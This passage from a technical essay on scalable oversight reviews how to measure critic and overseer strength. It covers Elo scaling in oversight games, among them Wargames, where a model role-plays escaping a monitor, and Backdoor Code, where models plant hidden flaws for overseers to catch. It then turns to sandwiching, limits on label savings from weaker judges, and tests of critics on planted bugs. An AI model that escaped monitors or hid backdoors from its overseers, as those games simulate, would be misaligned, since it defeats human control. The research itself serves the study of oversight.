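- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

In each game, every model played both the overseer and the overseen model, and the researchers gave it a rating for each role. Separate ratings matter because a model may be good at hiding things but poor at spotting them. The Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning from its overseer rating and its opponent's overseen rating. The researchers measured general ability by each model's Chatbot Arena rating.

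They expected the link between general ability $g$ and a game rating $E$ to have three parts:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ the model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements don't help. Between the two thresholds, each extra point of general Elo adds $\alpha$ points to the game rating. Above $g_2$ the model already plays as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their general ability.

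Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played the game, and their ratings showed both plateaus with a climb in between. The oversight games didn't always show all three parts, so the researchers used a statistical test to decide when a simpler shape fitted the data well enough.

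The fitted slopes differed a lot between games. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the policy is 400 points ahead in general Elo and the overseers may work in several steps.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general Elo rises | Overseen model's rating as general Elo rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than the overseen model's | Rises | 13.5% |
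| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

These slopes cause trouble for the idea of a capability gap. Let the overseer have general ability $g$ and the policy $g + \Delta$, with both on the sloping part of their curves. If the overseer's line has intercept $b_G$ and slope $m_G$, and the policy's has $b_H$ and $m_H$, then the policy's lead in the game is

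$$(b_H - b_G) + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H \Delta.$$

The gap $\Delta$ alone determines the result only if the two slopes are equal. In Debate and Wargames, $m_H$ is close to zero, so the last term nearly vanishes and the result depends mostly on the judge's ability. A given judge should then do about as well against a policy 300 points ahead of it as against one 50 points ahead.

The intercepts matter too. Debate and Wargames have similar patterns of slopes, but the estimated success rate is 51.7% for Debate and 9.4% for Wargames. Much of that difference probably comes from how the rules favour one side, which no general ability score can measure.

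A steep slope can also be misleading. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because they were more likely to produce a program that met the game's technical conditions. Among programs that met them, overseers caught the stronger models' work about as often as the weaker models'. The slope therefore isn't evidence that stronger models planted flaws that were harder to find.

The games differ considerably from assisted evaluation. None has a critic that writes comments for a separate judge, and in Debate the overseen models criticise each other's arguments. In Wargames the winner depends on another model's reading of a story. The Debate result held on several datasets, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both lines were mostly flat.

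### One large step or several small ones

The success estimates in the table assume that oversight can proceed in stages. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success with $n$ stages is a product:

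$$p(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the overseer's chance of winning stage $j$. More stages make each one easier but add another chance to fail. The researchers tried up to 20 stages and kept the number that gave the best result.

Whether splitting the gap into stages helps depends on the game. Suppose that in an invented game, models of equal general ability are evenly matched and one point of general Elo is worth one point of game Elo on both sides. With a gap of 400, a single stage succeeds 9.1% of the time. Each of two 200-point stages succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time, which is worse than using a single stage. If the rules instead give the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each and wins each 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages,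 the chance that all of them succeed falls to 52%.

The 9.4% estimate for Wargames is very close to the 9.1% that the Elo formula gives the weaker side at a gap of 400, but this is a coincidence. The 9.1% applies to one contest between players 400 points apart in the game's own rating, whereas the 9.4% applies to models 400 points apart in general ability, after the researchers have converted that gap with the fitted lines and chosen the best number of stages. If each estimate had come from a single contest, the policy would lead by about 394 points in Wargames and 323 in Mafia, and trail by 12 in Debate. The same 400 points of general Elo can therefore correspond to a very large difference in a game's own rating or to almost none.

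Even the 51.7% for Debate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking between the two answers at random.

All four estimates are also extrapolations. The tested models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. The researchers assumed that the fitted lines continue straight and never reach the upper plateau that their own theory includes. Where that plateau begins could make a large difference. The estimates would be too optimistic for stronger models if the overseers' ratings levelled off first, and too pessimistic if the overseen models' ratings did. The tested models are also old by now, and the strongest was GPT-4o.

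### What the Arena rewards

Arena voters choose the reply they prefer, which may not be the more accurate one. A model that writes warmly and formats its answers well can gain points without becoming a better critic. Engels and colleagues found that some of the weaker models strayed from the expected curve in the counting game, and they suggest that these models' Arena ratings may reflect people's tastes more than intelligence.

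Random error in the general ratings would make the fitted lines too flat, because it would scatter the models sideways around their true positions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which builds its own general score from 40 benchmark items, uses the uncertainty in its scores to bound how large this flattening could be. Systematic error is harder to correct. For example, if one company trains its models harder to please voters, all of its models will look stronger than they are.

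Researchers could replace the Arena scores on the horizontal axis with Epoch's index and fit the framework's lines again. For broad comparisons, the choice of index may not matter much. *Frontier Lag* audits how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best ones available, and its main results kept the same direction when Arena Elo or a third index replaced Epoch's. But a lag of a year or more is easy to see on any reasonable scale. A critic and a policy may be only a few months apart, in which case the choice of index could reverse their order.

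Changing the index doesn't remove the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say it isn't, and that they used one number for simplicity. They found that some companies' models do better at coding and worse with images than their overall ability predicts.

### Which run counts

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and thinking time that determine how much of its ability a model shows in a test. A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize that puts a model into simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends partly on how few actions it needs.

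ARC Prize runs the test with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize describes the standard harness as a minimal interface shared by every company's models. With this harness, the only reasoning a model can carry from one turn to the next is what it chooses to write in notes. The provider adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensing long conversations.

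In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness. ARC Prize's results table, which has one score per model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. If Claude Fable 5.2 criticised GPT-6.2 Astra's answers, it would be the stronger model by the standard-harness scores but the weaker one by the table.

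The earlier GPT-6 Astra shows how large the effect can be within one model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores for three of the six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Thinking time made a difference of 45 points with one harness and almost none with the other. The adapter's better results didn't come from more computation, since the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on games it solved both ways.

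OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which kind of run is fair. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that much of the model's confusion came from the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a common set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. By the time it tested GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize had decided to publish both results. It reasoned that the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

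Any measure based on tests has this problem, not just general scores. Averaging over many benchmarks should smooth out one odd harness if the effects of different harnesses are unrelated. But a model that loses its reasoning between turns will probably do badly on every long task, so adding more long tasks won't cancel the error. The published scales don't resolve this, because they follow different rules for set-ups. *Messier* keeps the most successful set-up for each model on each benchmark, while the outside results that Ho and colleagues collected generally don't use the same set-up for different models.

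For oversight, it makes sense to rate the critic by its score in the set-up where it will be used, because ability that its harness suppresses won't catch errors. The policy's rating should be its best known score, since its users may find a better set-up after the critic is in place.

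## Strength as accuracy on the problems being judged

Strength can be defined as accuracy at solving the problems being judged. The capability gap is then the policy's accuracy minus the critic's on the same set of questions. The invented policy described earlier solves 80% of its mathematics problems and the critic solves 65%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. This definition is useful because oversight fails on particular problems, while a general ability score averages over many tasks that the critic will never see. If the critic has to check answers about tax law, its results on image puzzles matter very little.

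Being able to solve a problem also helps an overseer check answers to it. If the question has one right answer, the overseer can compare its own answer with the policy's. Accuracy also works as a measure for people, who can take a test but have no parameter count. It reflects the effects of distillation, post-training and thinking time, even when nobody outside the company knows how the developers trained the model.

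### Sandwiching

The best-known experimental design of this kind is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts assess the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They are in a similar position to people supervising a future system that knows more than anyone, except that here experts can find their mistakes.

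In 2022, Anthropic tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter model. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes per question, though a story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

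| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did unaided. They were also overconfident. Their pooled answers reached the highest confidence level, 99%, on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do.

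Whether these people were weaker than the model depended on how the researchers ran the comparison. Each group originally had five members, but one person in each scored far above the rest without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and outperformed the model. Anthropic excluded both because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who lack something the model can provide, and acknowledged that this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless. On MMLU, the model answering directly only matched the average of the remaining four people. Giving it five solved examples raised its score to 61.9%, and having it write out twenty lines of reasoning and use the best one raised the score further, to 65.6%. When the four people's answers were pooled and weighted by confidence, they scored 66.0%, about the same as the model's best score.

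The time limit made the participants weak on QuALITY. A model can help someone short of time by finding the right passage, and the person can then check the quotation. That may not help a judge who has plenty of time but doesn't understand the subject, even if the gap in accuracy is the same.

These results are dated, as by 2024 Llama 3 8B had a higher MMLU score than the best model here, with less than a sixth of the parameters. The design also needs experts who are better than the model, so fewer tasks suit it as models improve. Researchers still use it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes product requirements documents, with the aim of matching expert supervision. The measure of success is how well the document reflects what the user wanted. That task has no answer key, so somebody's rating of the document has to replace "solving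 accuracy".

### Capability as a single number

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, turn this definition into an explicit assumption. They study questions on which two models, called consultants, give different answers and one of them is right. A weaker judge reads their discussion and decides. Each consultant $i$ has a capability $\kappa_i \ge 0$, the judge has a capability $\kappa_J$, and a single increasing function $f$ turns capability into solving accuracy:

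$$\text{Acc}_i = f(\kappa_i), \qquad \text{Acc}_J = f(\kappa_J), \qquad \kappa_J < \max(\kappa_1, \kappa_2).$$

A stricter version puts the judge below both consultants. A further assumption is that the judge's chance of picking the right answer from the two is one half when $\kappa_J = 0$ and never falls as $\kappa_J$ rises.

From this they prove that, for a weak enough judge, a discussion in which consultants can change their minds gives better verdicts than a debate in which they can't. A debate always ends in disagreement, which a very weak judge can resolve little better than chance. If the consultants may concede, and their confidence is a good guide to whether they are right, they will usually agree on the correct answer, and the judge only has to accept it. In the experiments, judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates.

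On one set of questions, the formula linking capability to accuracy says almost nothing, because any list of accuracies fits some increasing function of some list of capabilities. It becomes a real claim when the same $\kappa$ has to cover several sets of questions, or judging as well as solving. It then rules out several things that appear in the paper's own results:

- Two judges can't change places between subjects. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini beat Gemma-3-4B by 18.3% to 14.4% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, but lost by 11.4% to 20.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering over 100 subjects. The samples had only 153 and 88 questions, so chance may explain some of this. But when Jiang and colleagues compared stronger and weaker judges, they ranked them separately for each dataset.
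- Two judges with equal solving accuracy can't differ in how well they judge the same discussion. Both judges solved 22.8% of one set of GPQA science questions, but after debates between the same two consultants GPT-4o-mini was right 69.2% of the time and Gemma 46.8%.
- Arguments can't make a judge worse than a coin toss. GPT-4o-mini was right after only 34.7% and 32.6% of the debates on Humanity's Last Exam, depending on the consultants. It may sometimes have chosen neither answer, but that would have to happen often to explain the whole shortfall.

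### Why a weaker judge saves few labels

The clearest consequence of defining strength by accuracy is a theorem in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025). It concerns estimating how often a new policy is right. A model judge's verdicts cost much less than expert labels, but they may be systematically too generous or too harsh. The usual solution is to have the judge mark a large number of answers, $N$, and to have both the judge and the experts mark a small number, $n$. The small sample is used to estimate the judge's bias, which is then subtracted from the judge's average score on the large sample.

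Let $s = 1$ when an answer is right and $\tilde{s} = 1$ when the judge accepts it. The estimate of the policy's accuracy is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

If the judge accepts 85% of the large sample, and its acceptance rate on the small sample is 5 percentage points higher than the experts', the estimate is 80%.

The theorem compares the policy's accuracy $b$ with the judge's agreement rate $A$, which is how often its verdicts match the truth. If $0.5 \le A \le b$, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

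The proof has three steps. Dorner and colleagues begin with a refined version of the estimate above, which gives the judge's verdicts more weight when they are more informative. With unlimited verdicts, $n$ expert labels then do the work of

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Next they use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no other unbiased method does better. It remains to find the largest possible correlation. For a judge with $A$ above two-thirds, Dorner and colleagues show that this occurs when the policy is exactly as accurate as the judge and the judge rejects every wrong answer. Then

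$$\rho^2 = \frac{2A-1}{2A}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = 2A.$$

Since $A$ is below 1, the multiplier is below 2. Less accurate judges save even less.

Suppose the policy and the judge are each right 80% of the time, and the policy gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. If the judge rejects all 200 wrong answers, its own 200 mistakes must all be rejections of right answers. Half its rejections are then false alarms, and it takes expert labels to find that out. The proportion is the same if both are right 95% of the time.

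In this case the multiplier is 1.6, so 625 expert labels plus the judge are as precise as 1,000 expert labels alone. Other judges with the same agreement rate do worse, as these invented cases show:

| Judge, with 80% agreement | True positive rate | True negative rate | Expert labels needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every wrong answer | 75% | 100% | 625 |
| Errs equally often each way | 87.5% | 50% | 859 |
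| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 1,000 |

Accuracy therefore limits how much the judge can save, and how far it falls short of that limit depends on which mistakes it makes.

The theorem applies directly to solving accuracy only on yes-or-no questions, where a judge's verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right. With more options, a judge whose own answer is wrong can still correctly reject a different wrong answer. If a policy solves 80% of a set of four-option questions and a judge solves 75%, but they give different wrong answers on 10% of the questions, the judge's verdicts could be right 85% of the time. The theorem's condition would then fail, even though the judge is the worse solver.

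A critic's help can have the same effect. With the model's help, the MMLU participants in Anthropic's experiment beat the model's best score. If someone used the participants' assisted answers to grade that model, the limit of two would no longer apply. Assisted evaluation should therefore compare the policy's accuracy with the judge's accuracy with help.

Dorner and colleagues also extend the result to stronger judges. If the judge makes at least $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the policy, with $\epsilon$ no greater than 1, the standard method multiplies the value of the labels by at most $2/\epsilon$. The limit therefore depends on the ratio of the error rates. A judge with 99% accuracy makes half as many mistakes as a policy with 98%, so the limit is 4. For a judge with 61% and a policy with 60%, also one percentage point apart, the limit is about 2.05.

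In tests on models that are now old, the savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU with yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B.

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so a method that tolerates a little bias might do better. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They used the expert labels to work out a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then kept the estimates inside those ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. When they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, the reduction reached about 30%. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarce, but they fell far short of making the experts unnecessary.

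### Questions without an answer key

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy at solving problems, or its skill at classifying answers, only where they already know which answers are right. That excludes the tasks where oversight matters most. Sandwiching works around this limit by testing oversight on tasks where experts know the answers, but researchers still have to assume that the results carry over to harder problems.

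Partial knowledge can sometimes replace a full answer key. A specialist who can't solve a problem may still be able to rule out an option. A cardiologist, for example, might not know the diagnosis but be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows that such judgments can give an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy.

For example, a specialist might rule out one of the four wrong options at random on each five-option question. A model that answers wrongly will pick the excluded option a quarter of the time, so if it picks that option on 5% of all questions, it must be wrong on about 20%. This estimate needs nearly five times as many labels as a full answer key for the same precision. It would be off if specialists tended to rule out the silliest option, which a good model rarely picks.

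*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that an evaluator can sometimes measure a model's accuracy without new labels by asking the model further questions. The method uses an idea from software testing called self-correction. For instance, if a program is supposed to multiply by seven, its answers for 12 and 30 should add up to its answer for 42. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such structure.

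Accuracy is easier to measure in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof even if no person could have found it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for such proofs, in 11 days. Researchers can use this kind of checker to score a policy and a critic on problems that no expert has solved, but they then have less need for the critic, at least for checking whether a proof is valid.

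### Equal scores on different problems

Even with a perfect answer key, accuracy doesn't show which problems a model can solve. Suppose a policy and a critic each solve 80 of the same 100 problems. If they solve the same 80, the critic can't solve any of the 20 that the policy gets wrong. The critic could also solve all 20 of those and fail on 20 others. The accuracy gap is zero in both cases, but the second critic is likely to be far more useful.

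The MMLU result in Anthropic's study seems to be of the second kind. People and the model had equal scores when answering directly, and together they scored 18 points higher. Part of the gain may have come from better questioning, since more careful prompts also improved the model's score on its own. The consultants in the study by Jiang and colleagues also differed in which questions they could solve. When only one of them was right, it was the weaker one about 30–40% of the time.

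A judge's accuracy can be badly misleading when the policies it grades get right every question it does, and more. Dorner and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no questions such a judge ranks the policies in reverse. Suppose the judge is right on 70 of 100 questions, policy A on the same 70 and 10 more, and policy B on the same 70 and 20 more. The judge accepts answers that match its own, so on the 30 questions it gets wrong, it rejects the policies' correct answers and accepts their wrong ones. Policy A therefore scores 90 (70 + 20) and policy B scores 80 (70 + 10), although B is right more often.

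A milder version of this problem occurs with real models. As a judge, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy on MMLU, ranked ten leading models in a badly distorted order. In a simulation, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge with only 60% accuracy ranked models almost perfectly, because its mistakes were random and so affected every model in much the same way.

Splitting the test by subject does not seem to solve this, although a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in chemistry or law. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, the possible savings from using GPT-4 to judge a stronger Claude model varied considerably but never reached a factor of two. A more direct approach is to measure the critic's solving accuracy only on the questions that the policy gets wrong. In the example with 100 problems, this would be 0% for one critic and 100% for the other. But this accuracy depends on both models, so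 researchers would have to measure it again whenever the policy changed.

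## Strength as skill at finding errors

Because a critic's job is to find errors, the most direct measure of its strength is how many it finds in answers with known errors. Size, general ability and accuracy at solving problems are only indirect evidence of this skill and can mislead. For example, OpenAI's CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT, although both started from the same checkpoint.

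Skill at accepting and rejecting answers is a closer guide to skill at finding errors, but it can understate what a critic is able to find. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics pointed out the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### Four measures and two critics

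The obvious score is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. A critic can raise this score by objecting to everything, so researchers also need to know what share of the flaws it reports aren't real. They can also measure how much more accurate the judge's verdicts become after reading a critique, and how many more right answers the policy gives after using it to revise.

These measures can rank critics differently. In an invented example, a policy writes 100 programs, of which 60 work and 40 contain one bug each. Critic A finds 32 of the bugs but also reports a bug in 30 of the working programs. Critic B finds 20 of the bugs but reports a bug in 3 working programs. Without a critic, the judge gives the right verdict on 70 programs. When the policy revises, it fixes half of the bugs the critic found and breaks a third of the working programs the critic flagged.

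| Measure | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 80% | 50% |
| Share of reports that are invented | 48% | 13% |
| Right verdicts, if the judge believes every report | 62 | 77 |
| Right verdicts, if the judge checks reports and drops the false ones | 92 | 80 |
| Working programs after revision | 66 | 69 |

Critic A finds more bugs than critic B, but the policy produces more working programs when it uses critic B's feedback. A careful judge would do best with critic A, but a trusting judge would do better with no critic than with critic A.

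Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the last row. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are wrong without the critic, $r$ the share of those that come out right with it, and $d$ the share of right answers that come out wrong. The change in the policy's accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.4. For A, $r$ is 40% and $d$ is about 17%, a gain of 6 points. For B, $r$ is 25% and $d$ is under 2%, a gain of 9 points. If the policy were worse, with bugs in 80 of its 100 programs, and each critic's $r$ and $d$ stayed the same, A would add about 29 working programs and B about 20. Which critic is better can therefore depend on the policy.

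### Catching planted flaws

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained five models, all now long out of date, to summarise part of a text and to criticise such summaries. Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found something wrong with over 85% of the weakest model's summaries but less than 70% of the strongest model's. Even when people had found a flaw in a summary, critics gave helpful critiques less often if a stronger model had written it. But stronger models were also better critics, and this outweighed the added difficulty, so they criticised their own summaries more successfully than weaker models criticised theirs. The researchers saw no strong reason to think that this would always hold.

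The researchers also compared generating, discriminating and criticising on one scale. A model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers keep one. To test discrimination, they keep the answer the model considers less flawed. To test criticism, the model critiques each answer, a person rates how serious each valid criticism is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious criticism. Picking at random would beat a fresh answer from the same model 50% of the time, and picking perfectly would do so 75% of the time, ignoring ties. On summaries, the model's own choice worked better than its critiques, so it seemed to detect problems that its critiques left out. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques worked better.

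In a firmer test, some labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had in mind. Other labellers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with the model's critiques. The share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so they hadn't found more flaws simply by accepting bad suggestions.

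McAleese and colleagues used the same idea for code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing their source. They rated, among other things, whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it reported any bugs that didn't exist.

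CriticGPT caught the most planted bugs, followed by ChatGPT and then the human reviewers. The human reviewers reported far fewer bugs that didn't exist than either model did, and CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. CriticGPT was therefore stronger than ChatGPT on both measures, but stronger than the human reviewers only at catching planted bugs.

A model can also trade one kind of error for the other. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose among them with a formula that could favour longer ones. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. But *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) reports a method that, in a test on reviews of scientific papers, cut major overcriticism by 7.4 percentage points while covering almost the same share of real issues.

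A critic's measured skill also depends on which flaws it is tested on. On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, a version of CriticGPT without the search over candidates could be less thorough than ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A team that tested this version only on planted bugs would have overrated it. With the search, CriticGPT was more thorough than ChatGPT on both sets of bugs.

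McAleese and colleagues mostly assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better verdicts. When they tested this, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors decide, in 20 minutes, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that a critic can be good at catching bugs in everyday code and still not help a judge with harder code.

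### Gains from revision

Researchers now often measure a critic by whether the policy improves after receiving its criticism. This requires an answer key but no list of known flaws. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried to train critics for mathematics on this measure alone. When they rewarded a critic for right final answers, it became too cautious, and the policy changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but didn't correct many more mistakes. A larger reward for corrections made the critic too aggressive, and the policy changed more right answers to wrong ones.

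The solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first stage, the critic received a reward for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it also received a reward when the revised answer was right. With both critic and policy built on Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 45.7% to 58.4%. A critic trained only to imitate example critiques raised it to 51.8%.

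A critic that judges answers accurately can still give bad advice. Xi and colleagues also trained critics with several older methods and tested them on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Two of these critics told right answers from wrong ones with similar accuracy, 72.2% and 71.7%. After revision, the policy's accuracy fell by 5.5 points with the first critic and rose by 1.6 points with the second. The percentages fit a test of 254 questions, so the gap between the two outcomes is 18 questions.

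A policy may also improve because it gets a second attempt, regardless of the critique. In another of Xi and colleagues' tests, on a set of university-level questions called TheoremQA, the imitation-trained critic judged only 24% of a policy's answers correctly, yet the policy gained 8.1 points after revising. The critic from the two-stage method judged 51% correctly, and the policy gained 8.8 points. The critic's accuracy more than doubled, but the policy gained only 0.7 points more, so most of the gain probably came from the second attempt.

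The mathematics test by Jin and colleagues is open to the same doubt, because a difference of two problems could easily be chance. The policy solved 45 of 60 problems with help from a weaker critic and 43 without it. Given two or four attempts per problem, it solved 49 problems at least once, with or without the critic. Given sixteen attempts, it solved 54 with the critic and 52 without.

Jin and colleagues ran a random-critic control with another pair, Phi-4-14B as policy and the much smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct as critic, but not on these problems. For each question, they picked one of the critic's sixteen critiques at random and attached it to all sixteen of the policy's answers, so nearly every answer came with a critique of a different answer to the same question. The table shows how often at least one of the sixteen revised answers was right.

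| | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Random critique | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Critique of the answer itself | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The random critiques produced a little over half of the gain on the science questions and more than four-fifths of the gain on IFEval. So reading the actual answer seemed to help the critic, but much of the improvement didn't require it to find an error in that answer. A random critique could still contain a useful hint about the question, such as a condition to check. It could also lower the score. With four attempts per science question instead of sixteen, the policy reached 72.2% with random critiques, compared with 74.7% without any critiques.

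None of these runs includes the most useful comparison, in which the policy revises without a critique. Saunders and colleagues did include it, and revisions seemed to be better with critiques than without, but only when the model generated several critiques and chose the best. When the model generated eight revisions without critiques and chose the best, the result was possibly better still.

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) studies systems in which a second model reviews and revises a first model's draft. It separates the effects of solving the problem afresh, being asked to review, and the draft's content. On the multiple-choice questions where these effects could be distinguished, solving afresh explained most of the changes. On a coding benchmark, the request to review mattered more. An improvement after revision is therefore weak evidence of skill at finding errors unless the experimenters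 rule out these other explanations.

### The reader's share

The gain also depends on how well the policy uses criticism. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested the effects of the critic and the policy separately on writing tasks. When they kept the policy and its draft the same but used a larger critic, a model judge rated the critiques more highly, but on average the policy followed them hardly any better and its writing improved little more. When they gave the same critique of the same draft to a larger policy, it followed the critique more closely and its writing improved much more.

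Vasudev and colleagues found a more extreme case with agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. Their critic was a small model that predicted whether an agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. They measured the critic with AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. They tried four versions of the set-up with each agent on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The last column shows the best of the four.

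| Policy | Critic's AUROC | Success alone | Best success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.97 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.90 | 64.0% | 38.5% |

The critic was somewhat less accurate with MiniMax-M2.1, but that can hardly explain a loss of more than 25 points. MiniMax often abandoned work that would have succeeded. Building the critic on a model with 14 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion didn't make its predictions more accurate, though the researchers had only about 4,000 training examples. Their critic also never explained what was wrong, and a critic that writes proper comments might do less damage.

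Under their formula, such a critic raises the success rate only if the policy's failure rate $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the critic rescued about 12% of Qwen3-8B's failures ($r$) and spoiled about 56% of its successes ($d$). The formula still predicts a gain, because the policy failed 89% of the time and the break-even failure rate is 82%. In the full test of 202 tasks, one version of the set-up raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

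In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired each of four policies with three critics (the policy itself, a Claude model and GPT-5.6-Sol) and tested the pairs on three coding benchmarks. The critic reviews the policy's work at intervals and after certain events, such as repeated failures or a claim that the job is done. When it finds a problem, it sends a note with a suggested correction and a test for whether the problem is gone, and then follows up.

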